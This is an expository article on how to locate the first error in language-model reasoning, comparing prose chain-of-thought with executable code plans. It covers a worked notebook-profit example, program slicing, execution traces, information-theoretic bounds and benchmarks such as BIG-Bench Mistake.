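# Locating Errors in Language Model Reasoning: Executable Plans Compared with Chain-of-Thought

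## Chain-of-thought traces, executable plans and error localisation

Error localisation means identifying the step at which a piece of reasoning first went wrong, as distinct from noticing that the answer is wrong. A teacher with an answer key sees at once that a pupil's total is wrong, but may need several minutes to find the line that caused the error. The same is true of a language model's reasoning, and the length of the search depends partly on whether the model wrote prose or a program.

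A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models tend to answer multi-step questions better when they write out the steps first. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, could get models to do this. They called the method chain-of-thought prompting. The prose reasoning that a model writes before its answer is its chain-of-thought trace.

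A model can also write its reasoning as an executable plan, which is code that an interpreter (the software that runs a program) executes to produce the answer. An execution trace records which lines ran and what value each variable took. A semi-structured trace falls between prose and code, and consists of named steps with stated inputs and outputs. It may look like a program, but the model fills in every output itself, without an interpreter.

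Many systems now join several of these pieces into a pipeline, a sequence of model calls, tool calls (such as a web search or a database query) and code in which one step's output becomes another's input. When a pipeline produces a bad result, the person responsible for the pipeline has to work out which step caused it, much as the teacher does.

### From prose to programs

Two groups proposed executable plans for word problems in November 2022. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) observed that a model writing a chain-of-thought trace must both choose the calculations and carry them out, and that models were bad at carrying them out. They pointed out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of a correct result after fifty additions. So they had the model write Python and used an interpreter to run it. With Codex, average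 accuracy over seven sets of mathematical and financial questions rose from 56.7% to 68.9%.

Chen and colleagues' programs broke each problem into several statements rather than giving bare equations, and they gave the variables meaningful names, such as `interest_rate`, which the researchers found led to more accurate programs. Without worked examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as prose in the comments, which an interpreter skips. To prevent this, they made the model less likely to generate the comment symbol.

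In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same design and tested whether the gain came from the code format or from running the code. They had the model write the Python and then work out the result itself. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the model solved 23.2% of problems this way, against 72.0% when an interpreter ran the code. These figures measure correct answers, so they give little direct evidence of how easily anyone could find a fault in a program that gave a wrong answer.

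Two designs from the next year aimed more explicitly at making reasoning easy to inspect. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into translation, in which the model turns the question into a mixture of commentary and code, and problem solving, in which a deterministic program runs the code. The commentary lists numbered sub-questions and states which earlier answers each one depends on. Lyu and colleagues wanted the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that the stated steps match what actually produced the answer. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) applies executable plans to images. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the system writes a short program that uses the same vision model to find the muffins and then the children, and divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The run record shows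 8 muffins, 2 children and the answer 4. Surís and colleagues criticised models that go straight from image to answer because they offer "no way to audit the result of each step to diagnose failure".

The idea then spread to agents, systems in which a model acts over many turns by calling tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, let agents write their actions as Python, so they could store one tool's result in a variable, use it in another tool, and receive error messages. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tool calls, the best model succeeded 74.4% of the time with code and 53.7% with actions written as text. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, place PAL, Program of Thoughts and ViperGPT in a period when researchers got models to use tools by prompting alone. Researchers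 later trained models on examples of tool use, and then with reinforcement learning.

Commercial agents now work this way too. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* presents tools as a programming interface and has the model write code that calls them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends the same for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside systems, noting that a model may make mistakes when copying large documents from one tool to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which describes features in beta since November 2025, shows a script that finds employees who overspent their travel budgets. The script processes more than 2,000 expense items, using variables named `budgets`, `expenses` and `total`, and the model receives only the names and figures of the two or three people over the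 limit. The model therefore has much less text to read, but if the list is wrong, it cannot see the values needed to find out why, and those values are lost unless someone has logged them.

### A worked example

A small problem is enough to compare the forms. A shop buys 40 notebooks at $3 each. It sells 25 of them at $5 each and the rest at $1 off. What is the profit?

A correct chain-of-thought trace might run:

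> The shop pays 40 × 3 = $120 for the notebooks. After it sells the first 25, 15 are left. At $1 off, these sell for $4 each. The first 25 bring in 25 × 5 = $125 and the other 15 bring in 15 × 4 = $60. The profit is 125 + 60 − 120 = $65.

The same reasoning, written as an executable plan, has five input constants and six calculation lines. The comments on the right show the line numbers and the values from the execution trace.

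```python
bought = 40
unit_cost = 3
sold_full = 25
price_full = 5
discount = 1

cost = bought * unit_cost                      # line 1: 120
rest = bought - sold_full                      # line 2: 15
price_rest = price_full - discount             # line 3: 4
revenue_full = sold_full * price_full          # line 4: 125
revenue_rest = rest * price_rest               # line 5: 60
profit = revenue_full + revenue_rest - cost    # line 6: 65
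```

Three ways of getting it wrong cover most of what can happen.

| | What goes wrong | Wrong value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | Arithmetic slip in the prose: 25 × 5 = 135 | first revenue 135, should be 125 | $75 |
| Fault B | Wrong variable: `sold_full * price_rest` | second revenue 100, should be 60 | $105 |
| Fault C | Misreading of "$1 off" as "$1": `price_rest = 1` | price 1, should be 4 | $20 |

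Fault A, an arithmetic error, can occur in prose and in semi-structured traces because the model does the calculations itself in both. In the executable plan, the model only writes `sold_full * price_full`, and the interpreter calculates the product. Models in 2022 often made such errors. When Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers in GSM8K questions with large ones, chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's wording was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, which shows that the plan was intact and the arithmetic was wrong.

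Faults B and C can occur in either form. Both faulty programs run to the end and print a believable number, because multiplying 25 by 4 is as valid in Python as multiplying 15 by 4. Fault C is a translation error, a mismatch between the question and the program. Strictly, the term also covers Fault B in code, since that program doesn't match the question either. But in Fault B the model may have interpreted the question correctly and then used the wrong name, whereas in Fault C it planned a solution to a different problem.

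### Faults, failures and three separate jobs

In software engineering, a fault is a defect and a failure is the visible bad result it causes. In Fault B, the fault is line 5 and the failure is the answer $105. A failure can also be a crash, which can happen on a different line from the fault. If the model leaves out line 3, Python stops at line 5 because `price_rest` has no value, even though line 5 is correct.

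Detection is noticing that something is wrong, localisation is identifying the faulty step, and repair is replacing it with a correct one. A right final answer doesn't show that a system has done any of these, because a model asked the same question again may do better without anyone having found the mistake in its first attempt. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that many reported gains from self-correction arise this way. In part of their study, they therefore use an answer key to pick out the wrong answers, so that the model only has to locate the error in each and resume from there.

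*VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the work differently, using two models to debug programs that answer questions about pictures. The critic detects and localises errors in one step. It reads the program together with its execution trace, estimates how likely the program is to be correct and, if it predicts an error, marks the suspect code. The refiner then rewrites only that code. The marked code can be a single word, a line or several lines, so what counts as "the faulty step" depends on how finely the program is divided.

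### Local and non-local errors

The multiplication in Fault A is wrong, but the one in Fault B, 25 × 4 = 100, is correct, so a checker who saw only that line and its inputs would pass it. This difference affects every method of finding the two faults.

In *Watch Your Steps*, a study of semi-structured traces, Cohen and Cohen (2024) introduced the terms "local" and "non-local" for this difference. They showed a model example traces of imaginary Python functions running and had it write a similar trace for a new question. One task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. The trace looks up Cazorla's sport, looks up the sport in which one scores touchdowns, and compares the two. If the first lookup returns "rugby", the error is local, because that step gave the wrong output for its input. If the lookup correctly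 returns "soccer" but the comparison step receives "rugby", every step may be correct for its input and the trace is still wrong. This error is non-local, meaning that the steps were wrongly chosen, ordered or connected. Non-local errors were rarer than local ones in their data, and their most common form was a value copied from the wrong place, as in this example.

Fault B is a non-local error of this form. Code gives some protection here because a variable name passes a value along without retyping, so the copying slips that Anthropic warns of cannot happen inside a program. A program can still use the wrong variable name, as in Fault B.

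*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) includes a real trace with another kind of error. The model has to evaluate a nested product. It correctly reaches the answer, 25 × 1800 = 45000, but then multiplies by 9 a second time. The added line, "45000*9=405000", is correct arithmetic but doesn't belong in the solution.

Fault C is harder to classify, because whether an error counts as local depends partly on which steps someone chose to write down. Suppose the trace contains a step that takes the wording of the question and returns the price of the remaining notebooks. Given "$1 off", that step returned 1, so the error is local. The executable plan may have no such step, only the line `price_rest = 1`, which runs as written. In that case, the misreading happened before the line was written.

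The distinction also assumes that each step uses only its stated inputs. Cohen and Cohen call such a step modular. Formally, the probability of output Y given the step's name and inputs equals the probability of Y given the whole trace so far. Line 5 of the notebook plan is modular because it computes the product from `rest` and `price_rest` alone. A step that a model fills in may not be modular, because the model can draw on any earlier text, including text not listed among the step's inputs.

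### What counts as the location of an error

The usual definition is short. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models that reason with tools, marks each step *t* with an indicator E(t), which equals 1 where the reasoning first becomes incorrect or unreliable, and takes the location to be

`t_err = min { t : E(t) = 1 }`

with no location at all if no step qualifies. For Faults A, B and C this works well. It gets into difficulty when the wrongness does not sit inside a single step.

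An omitted step has no line number to report. Suppose the notebook plan has no line 5 and its last line reads `profit = revenue_full - cost`. Every remaining line can still be computed, and the answer is $5. *ARCHER* counts a missing tool call among the possible first errors, so the error has to be assigned to some step. The natural candidate is the first step that needed the missing result and went ahead without it. In a second trace in Cheung and colleagues, for example, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the model writes that the new total is 90 + 14 = 104. The sum is correct, but the model never subtracted the 8, and the retained part of the trace stops just before the line with 104. Choosing that step is sensible, but it is only a convention. Code sometimes identifies a step by accident. If the last line of the notebook plan had still mentioned `revenue_rest`, Python would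 have stopped there because the name was undefined. Steps can also be missing when the answer is correct. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, describes a strong model that often reached the right conclusion while skipping an intermediate result that the conclusion depended on.

An early error may also look fine until much later. Suppose the prose version of Fault B goes on to say that the shop sold 25 + 25 = 50 notebooks in all. The shop only ever had 40, so a reader stops at that sentence, although it correctly adds the earlier figures. The error is in the earlier step, 25 × 4. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, base their account of localisation on this gap between where an error enters and where it shows. For each block of reasoning, they ask whether the question and the preceding text support it, and whether it gives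 a valid basis for the next block. A checker that reads forward and tests only for support reports the first unsupported block. A checker that applies both tests can raise the alarm earlier, and never later, because it has more grounds for alarm. They also show that no rule based only on support from the question and preceding text can always find the earlier alarm. They add that even this alarm marks where the error becomes detectable, and that someone still has to trace it back to its source.

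A contradiction between two steps does not reveal which of them is wrong. In one trace of the notebook problem, 15 notebooks remain, but in the next step the remaining 25 bring in $100. In another trace, 25 remain, but in the next step the remaining 15 bring in $60. Both traces contain the same conflict between 15 and 25, but the mistake is in the later step of the first trace and the earlier step of the second. Only checking against the question, where 40 − 25 = 15, can show which step is wrong. Wang and colleagues treat such a pair as an unresolved region and split it into finer steps before locating the error.

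Recorded values help somewhat to locate errors. In the opening example of the VDebugger paper, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The variable `colors` holds two different values, but the program returns "yes". A reader can conclude from this that the last line is faulty, because it gives the wrong output for that input. Checking whether the two colours are correct requires the photograph, and if they are wrong, the first error is earlier in the program.

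Errors can also cancel. Suppose the prose contains Fault A, 25 × 5 = 135, and a second slip, 15 × 4 = 50. The profit still comes to the correct figure, 135 + 50 − 120 = $65. Correcting only the first slip changes the answer to $55, and correcting only the second changes it to $75. A test that counts a step as faulty if correcting it makes the answer right would therefore miss both faults.

Cohen and Cohen found a natural case of compensation. They took the step that compares two sports, removed one of its two inputs, and had the model run the step without access to the rest of the trace. The new output matched the original only 56.8% of the time. But when the model continued from the altered trace, it often added another comparison later, with the whole text in view, and got that one right. As a result, 97.4% of its final answers were still correct, so checking only those answers would have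 missed the disturbance.

The location of an error therefore depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps and which correct solution it was attempting. One could repair Fault B by leaving line 5 alone and subtracting $40 at the end, which would give $65, but this would not count as the fix because it abandons the plan's approach. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea when selecting data. From 88 wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems, it keeps the 58 that have a reliably identified first error and a local repair that preserves the original line of reasoning. The reasons for dropping the other 30 included formatting problems as well as unreliable diagnosis, so the proportion kept does not measure how many errors have a location. It does suggest that studies of localisation tend to use the tidier cases.

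### Measuring localisation

Any score needs a reference step that the scorer treats as the true first error. This reference sometimes comes from people and sometimes from a program that can check each step. Samanta and colleagues used three Claude models as judges and took the step that at least two of them named, or the median if all three differed. The judges were unanimous for 68% of traces and within one step of each other for 79%. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the judges' mistakes, and some presumably comes from the ambiguity just described.

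The strictest measure is exact first-error accuracy, the share of traces for which the named step is the reference step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prints a prompt for ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, that shows the standard way to elicit an answer. The model receives a solution in numbered paragraphs and has to return the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if it finds no error. In BIG-Bench Mistake, which *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses to retest newer models, models likewise have to find the first incorrect step, in five tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The −1 option means that the model also has to detect whether there is an error at all. A model that always answered −1 would be right on every flawless solution and wrong on all the others, so a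 single accuracy figure over both means little unless the share of flawless solutions is known.

Exact accuracy also gives every wrong answer the same score. For Fault B, the reference is line 5, and a prediction of line 6 scores zero, as does a prediction of line 1. Accuracy figures from short and long traces are not directly comparable either, because a random guess is correct one time in six on the notebook plan and far less often on a forty-step trace.

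Repair depends on which part of the reasoning can be kept. The clean prefix is the part of a trace before the first error. If a system discards the named step and everything after it, the remaining steps are free of error whenever the named step is at or before the reference step. Samanta and colleagues score the remaining steps as clean in exactly those cases. For Fault B, naming line 5 keeps lines 1 to 4, which are all correct. Naming line 2 also leaves a clean prefix but discards three correct lines. Naming line 6 keeps the fault, so any new attempt from that point includes it.

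A system could score 100% on this measure just by always naming the first step, but it would then start from scratch every time. To guard against this, Samanta and colleagues also report how far the named step falls before or after the reference. An early guess discards valid steps, which Cheung and colleagues call "over-withholding", while a late one keeps steps at or beyond the first error, which they call "unsafe overshoot".

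The paper's own method deliberately gives up part of a trace to limit the chance of an error in the rest. A scorer, which need not be accurate, assigns each step a risk, and the method keeps the longest opening stretch in which no step's risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using labelled traces so that the probability of an error in the kept part stays at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. A poor scorer does not break this guarantee, though it may leave very little to keep. The guarantee holds on average over traces that resemble the labelled ones, not for any single trace. It also covers only annotated errors, so if annotators marked an omission or inconsistency one step late, the kept part can include the step where the reasoning actually went wrong.

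## Why named intermediate values narrow the search for a fault

Fault B, the wrong variable in line 5 of the notebook plan, is easier to find in code than in prose for five reasons. Code marks where each step begins and ends. It names the earlier values that each step uses. An interpreter executes the code exactly as written, and it can record every intermediate value. A person can re-run or replace one step without changing the others. All five reasons hold for the notebook plan, but each fails for some programs.

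### Step boundaries

Two people discussing "line 5" of the notebook plan are looking at the same calculation. In the prose version, one sentence gives both revenues, so readers may disagree about whether it is one step or two. Numbering the prose steps would settle this without any code.

Fixed boundaries help only if the steps are small. A model could write the whole solution as `profit = 25*5 + 15*4 - 40*3`, and the faulty line would then be the entire calculation. Identifying the line is also not enough in a loop, where one line may run hundreds of times and go wrong only once. *LDB* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), a debugger for programs that language models write, divides code into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entry, one exit and no branches in between. It lists the blocks in the order they ran, with each pass through a loop listed separately, and samples from the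 list when it is too long for the model's prompt. The notebook plan has no branches, so it would be a single block. For arithmetic plans like this one, the line is a more useful unit, provided that the model puts one calculation on each line.

### Program slicing

A line of code names the variables it reads, so someone who finds a bad value can trace it to the line that produced it, then to the lines that supplied its inputs, and ignore the rest of the program. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, called the traced lines a slice and presented experimental evidence that programmers use slices when they debug.

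The journal version, *Program Slicing* (1984), defines a slice formally. A slicing criterion consists of a statement and a set of variables to watch there. A slice is any program made by deleting statements from the original that produces the same values for those variables at that point, for every input on which the original halts. The whole program is a slice of itself, so the aim is to find a small one.

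Weiser's method works backwards through a program, using only the variables that each statement changes and those it reads. The set of relevant variables starts with the watched variables. Whenever a statement changes a relevant variable, the method keeps the statement, drops that variable from the set and adds the variables the statement reads. It then adds any branch condition that decides whether a kept statement runs, traces that condition's variables in the same way, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

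Suppose a reader of the Fault B plan suspects `revenue_rest`, which has the value 100. Line 5 computes it from `sold_full` and `price_rest`, and line 3 computes `price_rest` from `price_full` and `discount`. The slice therefore contains lines 3 and 5 and three of the constants. The absence of line 2 is a clue, because the revenue from the remaining notebooks should depend on how many remain, yet no line in the faulty plan reads `rest`.

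Slicing helps much less when the final answer is the only value known to be wrong. In the same plan, the slice for `profit` contains five of the six calculation lines. Larger programs can have the same problem. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 statements each and found that the slices for different outputs overlapped heavily.

No algorithm can always find the smallest slice. Weiser's proof uses a program that reads a number x and then takes one of two branches. One branch runs an arbitrary computation that doesn't involve x and then sets x to 1. The other sets x to 2. The line that sets x to 1 belongs in the smallest slice for the final x only if the arbitrary computation finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore tell whether any computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

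Practical slicers produce slices that include everything relevant but may be too large. In 1981 Weiser already considered the objection that such slices might be too imprecise to use, particularly in programs with arrays and pointers, where a slicer usually has to assume that one value affects another whenever it might. A plan that stores each result in its own named variable avoids most of this imprecision. But even a perfect slice can't contain a line that the model omitted from the plan.

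### Exact execution

The interpreter rules out calculation slips such as Fault A, which shortens the search even when the answer is wrong for another reason. If a line in an executable plan produces a bad value, either the line or something it reads is wrong, and nobody has to check the multiplication.

In *SATLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) divide problem solving into parsing the question, planning the steps and executing them, and they point out that an interpreter takes over only the execution. To compare the errors that remain after parsing, they had a model translate problems into formulas and solve the formulas in prose, then examined cases where the model failed but a solver program found the right answer. On grade-school word problems, 57.5% of these failures were numerical errors and 42.5% came from incorrect reasoning. On a harder subset that required systems of equations, incorrect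 reasoning accounted for 72.5%. An interpreter removes only the numerical errors, so it prevents a smaller share of these failures as the planning gets harder.

The guarantee also covers only what the interpreter itself computes. When a ViperGPT program calls a vision model to find the muffins in a picture, the interpreter ensures the call happens, but the vision model may still miss a muffin.

### Recorded values and expected values

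Without an execution trace, anyone who wants to know an intermediate value has to work through the plan up to that point. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, illustrate how errors accumulate when a language model does this. If the model simulates each step correctly with probability 0.98, and its mistakes are independent, it gets 50 steps right with probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. With a recorded trace, the model can look the values up and only has to judge whether each one is plausible for the task. LDB uses recorded values this way, showing a model the values before and after each block and having it judge the block and explain its judgment.

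A recorded value is evidence of a fault only if someone knows what it should have been. Software testers call a source of such knowledge an oracle. One common oracle is a golden run, an execution of the program without the fault, and testers treat any departure from it as a sign that an error has spread. Winter et al. (2023) warn that this comparison can mislead when a program is non-deterministic. If its threads run in a different order each time, for instance, the traces may differ without any error. A newly written plan has no fault-free version to run, so whoever judges it must work out the expected values from the question, which means solving at least part of the problem again.

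Intermediate values can also expose faults that don't change the output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one line computes 3 × x where it should compute 2 + x, and a later line takes the remainder after division by 4. For x = 5, the faulty line gives 15 and the correct one would give 7. Both leave a remainder of 3, so the program returns the right result. For x = 4, the faulty line leads to a remainder of 0 instead of 2, so the result is wrong.

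They then measured how often wrong values disappear like this in Java programs with real faults. The rate was 0% when they tested individual methods (short named units of code) and 11.4% when they ran a whole program, a compiler with 132 known faults. They concluded that testers should check intermediate steps when testing whole systems but need only check the visible results of a single method. By that standard, recording values helps more in a pipeline with many stages than in a six-line plan, at least for noticing that something is wrong.

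### Re-running or replacing one step

Someone who suspects a step can test it by changing that step alone. In the Fault B plan, replacing the value of `revenue_rest` with 60 and re-running line 6 gives the correct profit, $65. Replacing `cost` with its correct value changes nothing, because it was already 120.

The test works only if the replacement is the right value for that variable, because wrong values can also produce the right answer. Setting `price_rest` to 2.4 makes line 5 compute 25 × 2.4 = 60, and the profit is again $65. Setting `cost` to 160 also gives a profit of $65. Someone who tried values until the answer was right could blame line 3 or line 1, both of which are correct. Like the comparison of recorded values, this test needs a judge who knows what each value should be.

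Finding a fault by re-running steps also requires that each step give the same result every time and have no side effects. A multiplication is safe to repeat, but a step that sends an email or updates a database may not be. A step in a semi-structured trace may also give a different result when run alone, as in Cohen and Cohen's experiment.

### Why a crash usually points closer to its fault

A fault produces a visible failure only if the faulty line runs (execution), it gives the program a wrong value (infection), and the wrong value reaches the output (propagation). In *PIE*, Voas (1992) proposed a way to estimate the probability of each of these three events for any part of a program. Voas had developed the analysis of infection and propagation in a dissertation, *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (1990), to find where faults can easily hide.

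In Fault B, line 5 always runs because the plan has no branches. It produces a wrong value unless the two groups of notebooks are the same size. If the shop had bought 50 notebooks, `rest` would also have been 25, and the faulty plan would have printed the correct profit. For the actual 40 notebooks, the value is wrong, and line 6 adds it directly to the answer.

Adnan and Kuhn use these three stages to explain why a crash is more helpful than a wrong answer for locating a fault. The interpreter checks the rules of the language as each line runs and stops when a line breaks one, for example by reading the tenth item in a list of nine. This check doesn't depend on what the programmer intended, so a crash tends to happen around the moment of infection, close to the fault. A wrong answer breaks no rule of the language and appears only after propagation. If a test compares the answer with the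 expected one, the error message points to the line of the test that made the comparison, which is the same wherever the fault is.

The distance between a crash and its fault varies a good deal. *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, 2010) examined bug reports for Eclipse, a large programming tool. Many reports included a stack trace, which lists the methods that were active when the program crashed, starting with the one that crashed. Among 3,940 fixed bugs that had a stack trace and could be linked to a fix, developers fixed almost 60% in one of the listed methods. Of those fixes, 40% were in the first method and 80% were in the first six. The crashing method was therefore the right place to look in only about a quarter of the 3,940 cases, but the list as a whole narrowed the search considerably.

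*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 356 of 741 crashing data science programs with a single error, the line that crashed was not the line that caused the crash. A language model either planted these errors or made them while writing the code, so the proportion may not hold for other programs. Still, the result shows that the line that crashes is often only a starting point for tracing back to the error.

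Executable plans for word problems seldom give even that much help, because they seldom crash. When Ye and colleagues ran program-aided solutions to grade-school problems, 25.7% gave a wrong answer and only 1.6% stopped with an error. Crashes were far more common on puzzles about family relationships, where 20.1% of solutions crashed and 21.0% gave a wrong answer. For arithmetic plans like the notebook plan, the search for a fault therefore nearly always starts from a believable wrong number.

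### Measuring the search in bits

Adnan and Kuhn put numbers on how much different kinds of feedback can narrow this search. They treat the fault as a single unknown line L among n lines. The uncertainty about L, called its entropy and written H(L), is at most log2 n bits, and it reaches that maximum when every line is equally likely. One bit is what a yes-or-no question yields when both answers are equally likely, so five bits are enough to pick out one line among 32. The value of some feedback o is the average amount by which it reduces the uncertainty, known as the mutual information:

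`I(L;o) = H(L) − H(L|o)`

A failing test can give three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict b (pass or fail), the returned value y, and the full execution trace τ. Adnan and Kuhn show that

`I(L;b) ≤ I(L;y) ≤ I(L;τ)`

The proof depends on the fact that the trace already contains the returned value, and that comparing the returned value with the expected one gives the verdict. A standard rule lets one split the information in τ and y together in two ways:

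`I(L;τ) + I(L;y|τ) = I(L;y) + I(L;τ|y)`

Someone who has the trace τ learns nothing more about L from the returned value y, so I(L;y|τ) is zero. Since I(L;τ|y) can't be negative, the chain rule for mutual information implies that I(L;τ) is at least as large as I(L;y). The same reasoning applied to y and b shows that I(L;y) is at least as large as I(L;b). Both results are cases of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data cannot add information about its source.

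In the notebook plan, two different faults can produce the same answer but different traces. Suppose line 2 wrongly read `rest = sold_full` and line 5 were correct. Line 5 would then compute 25 × 4 = 100, and the profit would be $105, as in Fault B. If these were the only two possible faults and were equally likely, the answer would give no information about which had occurred. The trace would give one bit, because `rest` would be 25 with the line 2 fault and 15 with Fault B.

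A pass/fail verdict gives at most one bit of information, and testing a trial repair usually gives far less. Adnan and Kuhn consider 1,000 possible edits, of which one is correct, so finding it takes about 10 bits. Testing one edit gives about 0.011 bits on average, because the edit will almost certainly fail.

There is a difficulty in applying this to a reader who already has the code. A deterministic plan and its inputs fix the whole trace, so a reader with unlimited time could work it out, and in the strict sense the trace would then add no information at all. It helps in practice because readers have limited time and make mistakes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that allows for this. They take a family 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use, and let H_𝒱(Y|X) be the smallest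 average prediction error (measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) that any of these methods achieves when predicting Y from X. The usable information is the reduction in that error from seeing X:

`I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X)`

An encrypted message strictly contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. Running a plan similarly turns code that is hard to follow into values that are easy to check. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead say that computation creates information when the observer has limited computing power.

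Usable information can also fall as a trace gets longer. Adnan and Kuhn note that a long trace may distract a model from the relevant part, so their inequality limits what a trace could contribute but doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit. When they gave models traces to help repair programs, the results were mixed.

### Counting the bits for Fault B

If exactly one of the notebook plan's six calculation lines is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, the initial uncertainty is log2 6, or 2.58 bits. A judge who knows the right values then reads the execution trace from the top.

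| Value checked | Recorded | Expected | Lines still suspect | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 6 | 2.58 |
| `cost` | 120 | 120 | 2 to 6 | 2.32 |
| `rest` | 15 | 15 | 3 to 6 | 2.00 |
| `price_rest` | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 1.58 |
| `revenue_full` | 125 | 125 | 5 and 6 | 1.00 |
| `revenue_rest` | 100 | 60 | 5 | 0 |

The four confirmed values narrow the fault to one of two lines, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Checking `revenue_rest` shows which line is wrong, but only if the judge checks it against the inputs it should have had. The judge has to notice that line 5 uses `sold_full` where it should use `rest`, or know independently that 15 notebooks at $4 bring in $60.

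Slicing shortens the search. If the judge checks `revenue_rest` first and finds it wrong, its slice leaves only lines 3 and 5 as possible locations of the fault. Confirming that `price_rest` is 4 then leaves only line 5, so the judge finds the fault in two checks instead of five. Checking `revenue_full` first would have helped less, because its correct value rules out only line 4.

### One fault and a competent judge

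The count is correct only if there is a single fault. If two of the six lines were faulty, there would be 15 possible pairs and the initial uncertainty would rise to 3.91 bits. A correct value would also be weaker evidence, because two earlier errors can cancel each other out.

Several faults are much harder for models to locate than one. Yang and colleagues asked models to name the lines that caused errors in programs, without running the programs. GPT-4o did this correctly for 39.0% of programs with one error and 20.3% of programs with several. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 48.3% to 15.1%. On a smaller sample, models trained to reason at length did better, and o1-mini fell only from 43.8% to 35.0%. These models all date from 2024, so the drop is more informative than the scores.

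Even with a single fault, a correct value shows only that a line did not cause this particular failure. If line 3 had read `price_rest = unit_cost + discount`, it would have given 3 + 1 = 4, the correct price even though the formula is wrong. The judge would pass the line, and the plan would go wrong with a different purchase price.

The judge's knowledge matters even more in Fault C, the misread discount, where line 3 is `price_rest = 1`. Line 3 now contains no calculation to check, and a judge who checks only the calculations finds them all correct: 40 × 3 = 120, 40 − 25 = 15, 25 × 5 = 125, 15 × 1 = 15 and 125 + 15 − 120 = 20. If the judge knows that $20 is the wrong answer, they can at least conclude that the fault lies outside these calculations, but otherwise they will approve the plan.

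To catch Fault C, the judge also has to compare the constants with the question. Adding the plan's five input constants to its six numbered lines makes eleven places the fault could be, or 3.46 bits. The judge has to check whether "$1 off" means a price of $1. The execution trace doesn't show this, and a judge who misreads the phrase the way the model did will pass the line. Adnan and Kuhn expect traces to be of little use against misread tasks because "the trace faithfully records a program that does the wrong thing".

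## How well errors can be located in prose reasoning and agent logs

Recorded values and named variables matter less if a reader can find errors in prose without them. In 2023, language models could not reliably find errors even in short, simple traces. Newer models mostly can, but they still miss the first error in most long agent logs.

### BIG-Bench Mistake and its retest

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them as separate skills in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chain-of-thought traces from PaLM 2, a Google model. The model wrote one step at a time, so each trace was already split into numbered thoughts. The five tasks were sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order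 (Dyck languages). They chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are unambiguous.

At least three people read each trace in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the traces in the bracket task. The readers stopped at the first wrong step, because a later step could be a valid deduction from an earlier mistake. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not hard for people to see. In one trace, the model had to sort four words. It left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step but put it back in the fifth, and its final answer was right.

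GPT-4 did best of the five models tested. It gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for 52.9% of traces when it judged each step separately, and for 39.8% when it saw the whole trace and had to name a step at once. Models asked for more judgements also flagged more mistakes in flawless traces. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm.

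To test correction, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first error was. The model wrote up to eight new versions of that step, then finished the trace from one that differed from the original. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. The phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title is generous, though, since more than half of the wrong answers in every task stayed wrong even with the true location.

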